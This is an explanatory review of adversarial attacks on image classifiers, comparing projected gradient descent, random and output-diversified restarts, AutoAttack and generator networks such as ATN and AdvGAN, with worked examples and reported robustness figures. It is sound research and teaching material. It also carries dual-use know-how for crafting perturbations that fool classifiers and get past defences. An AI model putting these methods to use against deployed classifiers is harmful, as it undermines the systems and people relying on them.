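# Neural networks that generate diverse adversarial noise, compared with projected gradient descent

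## Adversarial noise, projected gradient descent and noise generators

Adversarial noise is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda photograph that an image classifier labels correctly until noise is added, although the two versions look identical to a person. The standard way to find such noise is projected gradient descent (PGD), which runs a new search for each image in a series of small steps. The alternative is a generator, a neural network that an attacker trains once and then uses to produce noise in one pass or a few. A generator that also takes a random vector as input can produce many different noise patterns for the same image. Whether that makes it a better attack than PGD depends on whether the attacker wants strength against a known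 model, little computation per image, success against models the attacker has never seen, or variety for its own sake.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial noise in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they computed noise that reduced accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. The loss of accuracy therefore depends more on the direction of the change than on its size.

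### Budgets, access and scores

An attacker who could alter pixels without limit could paste in a different picture, so a test has to fix a budget. Write x for the image, y for its true label and δ for the noise. In the commonest kind of budget no pixel may move by more than ε:

−ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every pixel i

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call the set of permitted noises S. This set is a square for an image of two pixels and a cube in 150,528 dimensions for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Papers use different values of ε, which makes their results hard to compare. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, allowed 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. That is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.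 Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, allowed 16/255.

The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the noise budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, outputs and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the noise on one model, the surrogate, and then uses it on another, the victim, without having had any access to the victim. Szegedy and colleagues found that this can work. Noise built to make one small digit classifier misclassify every image also made a second network misclassify 20.3% of them, though that network made no errors on the clean images. Larger random noise caused no errors. Noise built on the second network caused only 6.6% errors on the first, an early hint that the choice of surrogate matters a good deal.

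Wang and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of attacked inputs that the victim classifier misclassifies. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) instead reports a fooling rate, the share of inputs for which the noise changes the predicted label. The two rates can differ only on images that the classifier misclassifies without the noise, so the difference is small for an accurate classifier.

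Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Testing with a weak attack can make it look too high. Dong and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with noise from a one-step attack. Its accuracy was 79.86% against one-step noise but 0.12% against twenty steps of PGD. It fell to 0.01% when they counted only the images that the classifier got right under every attack in their suite.

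### How PGD works

The loss L is a number that rises as the classifier's output moves away from the true label. Ordinary training lowers it by changing the model's weights. PGD holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the image, with this update:

new δ = Π( δ + α · sign( ∇ₓL( f(x + δ), y ) ) )

Here f is the classifier, and ∇ₓL is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens. One forward and one backward pass through the classifier compute the whole gradient. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, and the step size α sets how far each pixel moves. The projection Π returns the noise to the nearest point within the budget, which here means clipping each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε. Implementations also keep x + δ within the valid range of brightness. The attacker then computes the gradient at the new point and repeats the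 process.

Discarding the size of each gradient entry makes sense because the noise limit applies to each pixel separately. Changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so even a pixel with little influence should move as far as the limit allows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that for a linear classifier, one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient gives exactly the worst noise within the limit. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Dong and colleagues used 20 or 100 steps of ε/4.

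A classifier with two-pixel inputs illustrates the arithmetic. Its score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, where a positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The input (0.5, 0.5) belongs to A and scores 0.20. PGD starts from zero noise, with a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.04. It must lower the score to raise the loss. The score falls when x₁ falls and x₂ rises, so the sign of the loss gradient is (−1, +1) at every step.

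| Step | Noise before projection | Noise after projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0, 0) | 0.20 |
| 1 | (−0.04, 0.04) | (−0.04, 0.04) | 0.08 |
| 2 | (−0.08, 0.08) | (−0.08, 0.08) | −0.04 |
| 3 | (−0.12, 0.12) | (−0.10, 0.10) | −0.10 |

The third step exceeds the budget, so the projection clips the noise to (−0.10, 0.10), a corner of the square. A fourth step would end at the same point, because no permitted noise gives this classifier a lower score.

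The label had already flipped at the second step, though, and many other noises flip it too. For example, the weaker noise (−0.10, 0.05) gives a score of −0.05, which is also class B. A noise (d₁, d₂) succeeds whenever 2d₁ − d₂ is below −0.2. Within the square, the noises that meet this condition form a triangle with corners at (−0.10, 0), (−0.10, 0.10) and (−0.05, 0.10), which covers one sixteenth of the square's area. PGD run to the end finds only one point of this triangle, at one of its corners.

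In two dimensions, an attacker could find the triangle by trying random points. This is much harder with real images, which have many more dimensions. For a linear classifier with 150,528 inputs and weights of equal size, the worst noise in the budget shifts the score 672 times as far as a typical random draw from the same budget, because most of the random changes cancel out. The successful region can contain an enormous variety of noises and still be almost impossible to hit by chance.

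Evidence suggests that real networks have broad regions of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for such regions, in contrast to the low-probability "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had pictured. In their linear account, any direction with a positive dot product with the loss gradient works if ε is large enough. That account has not held up well as a description of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it and found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. But the conclusion about regions does not depend on the linear account. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), discussing earlier explanations, also counts the discovery of dense adversarial regions against the pockets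 view. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and found many separate peaks of similar loss within the perturbation budget around a single image. The loss on a straight line between two peaks stayed well above that of a random point.

### Adversarial training

Defenders need adversarial noise as well, and in bulk. Adversarial training fits a classifier to attacked images so that it resists attack. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem, in which θ stands for the classifier's weights:

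min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. The defender runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, takes one training step on the results, and repeats the process with new images, since the old noise is out of date once the weights change. A low value of the whole expression would guarantee that no permitted noise does much harm. But no one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the guarantee depends on how well the search approximates it. The classifier that fell from 79.86% to 0.12% shows how much harmful noise a poor search can miss. Later evaluations therefore relied on stronger tests, such as random restarts and the attack suite AutoAttack.

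The inner search also takes much of the computing time. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) objected that existing methods solve a separate problem for every image, and proposed using one network to produce the noise for all of them. They argued that noises for different images may have common structure, which a shared network can reuse but a fresh search for each image cannot.

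### Generators

A shared network of this kind is a generator. The basic formula is

δ = ε · tanh( g(input) )

where g is a neural network with weights φ and one output per pixel. Those outputs can be any numbers. The function tanh squeezes each into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying by ε turns that into the range the budget permits, so the noise needs no projection. Jiang and colleagues build their last layer this way, as do Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*.

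Tanh has the drawback of flattening out towards its limits. A raw output of 3 already gives 99.5% of ε, and the slope there is about 0.01, so pixels near the edge of the budget pass back very little signal for further training. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) drops tanh and projects the output into the budget to let the generator explore more widely. Poursaeed and colleagues shrink the whole pattern by a single factor whenever it exceeds the budget. The choice between clipping and shrinking can affect the attack's strength. In the two-pixel example, clipping raw noise of (−0.20, 0.05) gives (−0.10, 0.05) and a score of −0.05, while shrinking it gives (−0.10, 0.025) and a score of only −0.025.

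To train the generator, the attacker adds its noise to an image, runs the result through the classifier, whose weights stay frozen, and passes the loss back through the classifier into φ. The chain rule gives the gradient for φ as

∇φL = (∂δ/∂φ)ᵀ · ∇ₓL( f(x + δ), y )

The last factor also appears in the PGD update, so normal generator training uses gradients too. The two methods differ in when they compute them. PGD computes gradients for each image during the attack and uses them to change only that image's noise. Generator training computes them in advance and stores their effect in the weights φ, which shape the noise for every later image. This is usually called amortisation. It removes the need to compute gradients for each new image, but one set of weights must serve all images, whereas PGD fits its noise to each.

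Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained their generators in this way and pointed out that a trained generator needs no gradients or further access to the classifier. It can be faster even than FGSM if it is not much larger than the model it attacks. Baluja and Fischer also mention training a generator from a reward signal, without gradients from the classifier. One of the networks that Jiang and colleagues built, however, takes the current loss gradient as an extra input alongside the image, so it needs gradients both in training and during every attack.

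### What goes in, and what "diverse" means

The input to g determines how many different noises an attacker can get from it. A generator that takes only the image, such as those of Baluja and Fischer, produces one noise per image, and running it again produces the same noise. Mopuri and colleagues give their generator only a latent code, a vector of ten random numbers between −1 and 1. Each new code can produce a new noise, but the network doesn't receive the image, so the noise has to be universal, meaning that a single noise works on most images. Dong and colleagues give one of their generators both the image and a latent code, so it can produce many noises for one image, each fitted to that image.

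The universal generator of Poursaeed and colleagues is a borderline case. It takes a random pattern as input, and they suggest that changing the pattern would produce diverse noises. But they keep the pattern fixed during training, so the loss never measures the noise that other patterns would produce.

"Diverse" has different meanings in papers on adversarial noise. It can mean that the pixels differ, which Dong and colleagues measure as the average distance between pairs of attacked images. It can mean that the classifier's internal features differ. Mopuri and colleagues encourage this with a diversity loss, a training term that compares the values at a chosen layer of the classifier and rewards different noise for different latent codes. It can also mean that the wrong labels differ, so that one noise makes the classifier label the panda a bus and another makes it label the panda a teapot.

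Two noises can differ in their pixels but produce the same internal features and the same label, even in a two-pixel image. The noises (−0.10, 0.05) and (−0.075, 0.10) both give a score of −0.05, which is the only internal feature this classifier has, and both give the label B. Wrong labels are also an unreliable measure of diversity because one fixed universal noise can send different images to many different labels. Many different wrong labels across a test set therefore do not prove that the latent code had any influence.

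If an attacker trained a generator only to raise this two-pixel classifier's loss, the noise it produced from every latent code would tend towards the same corner, (−0.10, 0.10), because no other permitted noise has a higher loss. This failure, in which the output hardly depends on the latent code, is called collapse.

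## How gradient attacks vary their own noise

A single run of PGD is a weak baseline because it climbs towards only one of the many local maxima of the loss around an image, so it offers no more variety than a collapsed generator. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran 100 steps of PGD against the ten top-ranked CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Robust accuracy was 2.1 to 6.9 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, the standard suite of four attacks. A generator that beats one run of PGD may therefore still be a weak attack. The fairer comparison is with gradient attacks that make several varied attempts per image.

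### Random restarts

The simplest way to vary PGD is to start each run from a different random point. The attacker draws the starting noise for every pixel uniformly from −ε to ε, runs PGD, and repeats this perhaps 20 times. The attack succeeds if any run changes the predicted label, so extra restarts can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it.

Extra runs of PGD often lower a defence's accuracy very little. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, attacked six published CIFAR-10 defences with one run of PGD and then with 20. The extra runs lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points on five of the defences and by 3.2 points on the sixth.

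Restarts of projected gradient descent (PGD) tend to reach similar losses with very different noise. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around an image and found peaks with similar losses and no outliers. The noises were about as far apart as random points within the noise budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Because the losses fell in a narrow range, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better noise than PGD does.

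Random starts also give nearly the same classifier outputs, because the random changes mostly cancel out. Tashiro and colleagues measured this on 100 CIFAR-10 images with ten random starts each. The average distance between the output vectors was 0.38, and after two steps of PGD from random starts, it was still only 0.43.

The update rule also affects how much the noise varies. According to *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), PGD-type updates tend to move toward the same local optimum. The paper's attack uses conjugate gradients, which combine each new gradient with earlier search directions. A single 500-step run with no randomness did about as well as five random restarts of 100 steps each, which suggests that the variety came from the search path rather than the starting points.

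### Output Diversified Sampling

Tashiro and colleagues changed only where PGD starts. Their method, Output Diversified Sampling (ODS), spreads the starting points out in the space of the classifier's outputs. The output f(x) is the vector of raw scores, one per class, before the classifier turns them into probabilities.

For each restart, the attacker first picks a random point in the budget and draws a random vector w, with one number between −1 and 1 for each class. The weighted sum w · f(x) rises when the scores with positive weights go up and those with negative weights go down. The attacker then takes two steps that raise this sum:

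new x = Π( x + η · sign( ∇ₓ( w · f(x) ) ) )

The step size η equals ε, so two steps can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Ordinary PGD on the usual loss then starts from the resulting point. Each restart draws a new w.

Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship. PGD will often move towards dog, the class with the second-highest score. A draw of w = (−0.4, −0.8, 0.9) rewards a higher ship score and penalises dog more than cat, so PGD starts from a point where it is more likely to reach ship. Another draw might favour dog. The starting points don't have to be misclassified, because PGD still runs from them. ODS starts had an average output distance of 6.41, compared with 0.38 for random starts on the same kind of test.

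An ODS step costs about as much as a PGD step, so Tashiro and colleagues took two steps away from PGD to keep the totals equal. They attacked adversarially trained classifiers with 20 restarts per image and averaged three trials:

| Dataset | Budget ε | Steps per restart | Robust accuracy, random starts | Robust accuracy, ODS starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
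| ImageNet | 4/255 | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

The gain on MNIST is tiny. Tashiro and colleagues suspect this is because the MNIST classifier is closer to linear, so varying the pixels already produces fairly varied outputs.

The effect was larger on the six published defences. With 20 restarts each, ODS starts gave robust accuracies 0.84 to 16.97 points lower than random starts did. The defence with the largest difference had a robust accuracy of 59.69% after one run of PGD, 56.49% after 20 random restarts and 39.52% after 20 ODS restarts. It fell from third to last among the six. A poor choice of starts can therefore rank defences in the wrong order as well as overstate the robustness of them all.

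The first ODS restart sometimes did worse than the first random one, because a random direction in output space may not help the attack. The advantage of ODS appeared with more restarts, when at least one direction worked. The same should apply to a diverse generator, so an evaluation that takes only one noise per image can miss the benefit of its diversity.

ODS can also work without the victim's gradients. Tashiro and colleagues computed the directions on one ImageNet classifier, the surrogate, and measured the outputs of another. The average output distance was 0.79, against 0.07 for random noise of the same size. Surrogates with random weights did not produce this spread. In one attack that repeatedly queries the victim for its scores, ODS directions cut the number of queries by a factor of two to three.

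The ODS attack performed comparably to TREMBA when the ODS attack began from noise transferred from surrogate models. TREMBA is a query attack that trains a generator on surrogates and then searches the generator's small input space. It needs a separate generator for each wrong class it targets, whereas ODS needs no training beyond that of the surrogates.

### Targeted restarts

An attacker can also vary the noise directly by aiming each run at a different wrong class. A targeted run for class t raises z_t − z_y, the raw score of class t minus that of the true class y. Nine runs cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) named their version MultiTargeted and used it to reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier to 44.03%. Tashiro and colleagues then reached 44.00% with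 a tuned version of ODS, using 3,000 gradient steps per image compared with 180,000 for MultiTargeted.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared nine targeted runs with five random restarts of an untargeted attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 classifiers. The targeted attack had the advantage of four more runs, but the gap exceeded 11 points for three classifiers, and four more random restarts would be unlikely to close it. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

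With a thousand classes, running the attack once for every wrong class takes too much computation, so Croce and Hein target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. Those are not always the easiest to reach. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) picks targets by assuming that the network is almost linear over distances the size of the noise. The resulting attack beat AutoAttack on several CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers and ran more than five times as fast.

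### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that nobody has to tune for each new defence. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD, a version of PGD with an adaptive step size, makes one run of 100 steps on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.
- A targeted APGD makes nine runs of 100 steps on a different loss, with one wrong class per run.
- FAB uses gradients to look for the smallest noise that changes the label, again with nine target classes.
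- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, which lets the search cross the whole budget in one step. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 classifiers, and APGD beat all six on the cross-entropy loss for 32 of them.

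The second loss fixes a weakness of cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes very confident. If the three highest raw scores are 20, 0 and −10, the total probability of the wrong classes is about 2 in a billion. Multiply all the scores by ten and it falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero as well and PGD cannot move, even though the classifier gives every image the same label as before. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another name for the raw scores:

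DLR = −( z_y − highest score of a wrong class ) / ( z₁ − z₃ )

Here z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, DLR is −20/30 before the multiplication and −200/300 after it, so multiplying the scores does not change it. The targeted runs use a variant of this ratio.

On one published CIFAR-10 classifier, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and APGD with cross-entropy left the classifier at 79.67% robust accuracy. The full suite of attacks brought it down to 40.22%. Varying the loss can also help within a single run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that no single loss was reliable, and that combining cross-entropy with a second loss in the same run lowered robust accuracy by a little over one percentage point on average.

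AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On another CIFAR-10 classifier, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%. The two APGD attacks lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. Accuracy under all four combined was 18.50%, lower than under any one of them, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published classifiers without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps. Nine tests of defences with random components also all gave lower figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

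Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about gradient attacks held up fairly well on their own CIFAR-10 classifier, whose accuracy under attack fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. For many later defences, the published accuracy under PGD was a poor guide to robustness.

### Gradient masking

Croce and Hein list gradient masking among the common causes of bad evaluations. A model's gradients are masked when they no longer lead an attacker to harmful noise that still exists. For example, suppose we replace the two-pixel classifier's score, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, with +1 wherever it is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. Every input keeps its label, so the same noises succeed as before. But the output is now flat on each side of the boundary, so the gradient there is zero and PGD started from zero noise never moves. An evaluator who relied on that run would record the image as robust.

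In this small case, 20 random starts have a 72% chance of hitting the successful triangle, but random starts would rarely make a failed attack succeed on a real image.

Real defences can mask gradients by making the network extremely confident, as in the cross-entropy example, or by adding random noise to it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that claimed white-box security without a formal certificate, and found that seven relied on such masking.

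According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong warning sign of gradient masking is that attacks without gradients succeed where white-box attacks fail. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. The classifier on which Square Attack beat both versions of APGD shows this sign. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, compares white-box and black-box results as one of its checks before the main attacks. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a widely used list of five signs misses some cases, so a defence can show none of them and still owe its apparent robustness to masking.

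Gradient masking should also hinder generators, because a zero gradient provides no signal for normal generator training. Training the generator on an unmasked surrogate model avoids this problem if the resulting noise also fools the masked model.

### The present level on CIFAR-10

RobustBench still uses AutoAttack as its standard attack, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. The leaderboard also reports a lower robust accuracy when another attack produces one. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the top entry has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It is a large network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first.

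The second entry, which adds an operation called MeanSparse to the same network, shows why the extra column matters. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an APGD attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers that to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a result outside the leaderboard of 74.97% under AutoAttack with a vision transformer, a different type of network. The best result is therefore about 74% or 75%. For comparison with older results, Mądry and colleagues' classifier scores 44.04% on RobustBench, the best entry from 2019 scores 59.53% and the best from 2023 scores 71.07%. A classifier with no adversarial training scores 0.0%.

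Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with larger networks and more data. In their small study, people also labelled only about 90% of attacked images correctly, because the noise had changed some of the tiny images so much that the original label no longer fitted.

Older robust accuracy figures measured with PGD alone should be adjusted downward, by an amount that depends on the defence. Bartoldson and colleagues report that 40 steps of PGD on a margin loss and AutoAttack usually give results about one percentage point apart. When gradients are masked, the gap can be tens of points. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robust accuracy is particularly sensitive to the attack's settings.

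Good evaluation now takes much less time. Xie and colleagues changed the loss to the highest probability of any wrong class minus that of the true class. Their single attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 classifiers, in about 3% of the running time. With a targeted APGD attack added, it beat AutoAttack on every classifier, by at most 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time. When they combined 17 attacks against the top ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, nine lost at most 0.18 points more accuracy than under AutoAttack, and the tenth lost 0.99 points more. If a generator lowered the accuracy of classifiers like these by even one point more than AutoAttack does, it would be finding noise that a large collection of gradient attacks had missed.

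## Adversarial Transformation Networks and AdvGAN: one network pass in place of many gradient steps

Generator attacks began in 2017, three years before AutoAttack. Their inventors tested them mainly on classifiers without adversarial training. A single run of PGD can fool such classifiers on nearly every image, so a success rate above 95% on them is unremarkable. The results on speed, defended classifiers and a public contest are more informative.

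### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer call their generator an Adversarial Transformation Network (ATN) and built it in two forms. One outputs noise and adds it to the image. The other redraws the whole image, as an autoencoder does when it compresses its input and reconstructs it, but with changes that fool the classifier. Each network aims at a single wrong class t, and training minimises

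β · D( g(x), x ) + D( f(g(x)), r(f(x), t) )

Here g(x) is the altered image, f gives the classifier's probabilities, and D is a loss that grows with the distance between its two arguments. The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. The second pulls the classifier's output towards a chosen set of probabilities, r. A smaller β lets the network change the image more.

Baluja and Fischer's r reranks the classifier's output. It raises the probability of class t to 1.5 times the highest probability, leaves the other probabilities unchanged, and then rescales the total to 1. Suppose the classifier gives a handwritten 3 a probability of 0.80 for 3, 0.15 for 8, 0.05 for 5 and almost nothing for 7, and the attacker wants a 7. Reranking sets 7 to 1.20 and divides everything by the new total of 2.20, so the goal is 0.55 for 7, 0.36 for 3, 0.07 for 8 and 0.02 for 5. The simplest r would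 give class t a probability of 1 and every other class 0, but reranking keeps the old order below the top place, which is meant to limit the changes to the image. Training needs no true labels, because the goal comes from the classifier's output.

On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained three network designs for each of the ten digits. Average success was 62% to 69% at the highest β and 89% to 96% at the lowest, where the altered digits looked less like the originals. In more than 90% of the successful cases, the classifier still ranked the true digit second. The loss penalises large changes but doesn't cap their size, so these rates can't be compared directly with PGD's at a given ε.

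The attacks transferred poorly. One set of networks succeeded 82.5% of the time on the classifier used in training and 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four others. The success rate was 15.7% on one of those four that differed from the original classifier only in its random initial weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rates on the two not used in training to 34.7% and 64.1%.

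For ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, a strong classifier at the time, and tested each network on 1,000 images:

| Output | Network design | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Small, built on the classifier's first layers | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Noise | Very large, fully connected output | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
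| Whole image | Small, built on the classifier's first layers | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Whole image | Small, with resizing layers | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Whole image | Medium, convolutions then deconvolutions | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |

The failures on volcano are odd, because Baluja and Fischer chose the training settings for all 20 networks using volcano alone. Each network trained for only 6,400 steps, and separate settings for the noise-only form might have helped.

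### Different designs, different noise

Baluja and Fischer also observed that the designs altered images in different ways. Two of the whole-image designs produced checkerboard patterns, while the one with resizing layers produced smooth images. The noise-only networks concentrated their changes along the edges or in the corners. The very large one added part of a faint soccer ball in the same place on every photograph.

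They contrasted this variety with the noise from gradient attacks, which they described as looking much alike. Their evidence is a set of pictures, without measured distances or gradient noise for comparison. PGD can also produce very different noise for one image. Mądry and colleagues got nearly perpendicular noise vectors from random restarts. The pictures do show that separately trained networks can find visibly different solutions for the same classifier and wrong class.

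Each network on its own produced much less variety. The noise-only networks added almost the same pattern to every photograph, so they had in effect learned universal noise. An ATN-type attack described in *CAAD 2018* (2018) went further and made every classifier tested label every image "jigsaw puzzle". It was trained against eight classifiers and placed fourth in a contest for untargeted attacks, so an attack can do well in competition with hardly any variety in its wrong labels.

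### AdvGAN and its three losses

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a second network to judge whether the attacked image looks real. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In their attack, AdvGAN, the generator G takes an image and outputs noise. The discriminator D sees both clean and attacked images and estimates the probability that each is clean. The generator minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

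- The attack loss is max( highest score of any other class − score of t, 0 ). It falls to zero once the classifier prefers the target class t.
- The discriminator loss is the average of log D(x) + log( 1 − D(x + G(x)) ). The discriminator tries to raise it, and the generator lowers it by making attacked images that pass as clean. In practice Xiao and colleagues used a least-squares version, which trains more stably.
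- The size loss is max( 0, ‖G(x)‖ − c ), where ‖G(x)‖ is the Euclidean length of the noise. It costs nothing up to length c and grows steadily beyond that.

For the tests they also held every pixel to a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

The discriminator also seems to raise the attack's success rate. With the attack loss and a plain penalty on size, which resembles Baluja and Fischer's objective, success on MNIST was 86.2%. Replacing that penalty with the size loss above raised it to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%. The reason is unclear, since an extra constraint would normally leave the generator less freedom to attack.

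On 100 ImageNet-type photographs, with pixel changes of at most 0.01, every attack succeeded. Xiao and colleagues showed people each attacked photograph next to its original and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the attacked one 49.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would produce. Xiao and colleagues did not test PGD images, which might have done as well with noise this small.

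### A stand-in for a hidden model

An attacker can't get gradients from a hidden model, so Xiao and colleagues trained a stand-in by distillation, which means fitting one network to reproduce another's outputs. In the static version, they fitted the stand-in on clean images and then trained AdvGAN against it. But two models that agree on clean images may disagree on attacked ones. The dynamic version alternates between training the generator for a while, sending its attacked images to the hidden model, and refitting the stand-in on the answers. Xiao and colleagues report these success rates:

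| Model attacked | Gradients available in training | Static stand-in | Dynamic stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 97.9% | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 97.1% | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 98.3% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 94.7% | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 99.3% | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The stand-in had the same architecture as model C, which probably explains the high static figure for that model. The dynamic version works far better, but it queries the victim throughout training, so the last column is weak evidence of how well AdvGAN's noise transfers.

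### Speed

Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN made 1,000 adversarial images in under 0.01 seconds, while FGSM took 0.06 seconds and an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner took more than three hours. They did not report a time for PGD. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *AI-GAN*, repeated the comparison and included PGD, which took 0.7 seconds. In a separate test, *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (2019) reports 0.52 seconds for a similar generator, 1.7 for FGSM and 18.4 for the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD.

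None of these times include training the generator. If Bai and colleagues' 0.7 seconds also covers 1,000 images, an attacker could run PGD on about five million small images during one hour of generator training. An ATN for ImageNet took hours to train. On small images, training a generator is worthwhile only if an attacker needs enormous quantities of noise or needs each perturbation almost instantly.

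*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) also found a one-pass generator faster than PGD, with a median time near zero compared with about 60 seconds. PGD's median reflects the 60-second time limit, which it reached only on inputs where it found no attack. On vulnerable inputs, it finished almost at once. The generator was less effective than methods that take more account of the input.

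### AdvGAN against defended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues next tested AdvGAN on adversarially trained classifiers. The attacker did not know about the defence and had built the noise on an undefended version of the classifier. They state that AdvGAN beat FGSM and the optimisation attack, which is true in 14 of their 15 cases. The exception was an MNIST classifier trained with iterative attacks, where FGSM succeeded on 9.0% of images and AdvGAN on 6.6%. Across all cases, AdvGAN's success rates ranged from only 5.6% to 29.5%.

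PGD is missing from that comparison too. When Bai and colleagues added it, PGD did better than AdvGAN in seven of twelve cases and worse in five.

The public contest was a harder test. For MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017), Mądry's group trained a robust digit classifier and kept its weights secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images, with a budget of 0.3, and the entry that left the classifier with the lowest robust accuracy won. AdvGAN finished first, though the classifier still read 92.76% of its images correctly. PGD run on three adversarially trained copies of the network came second with 93.54%, a difference of 78 images.

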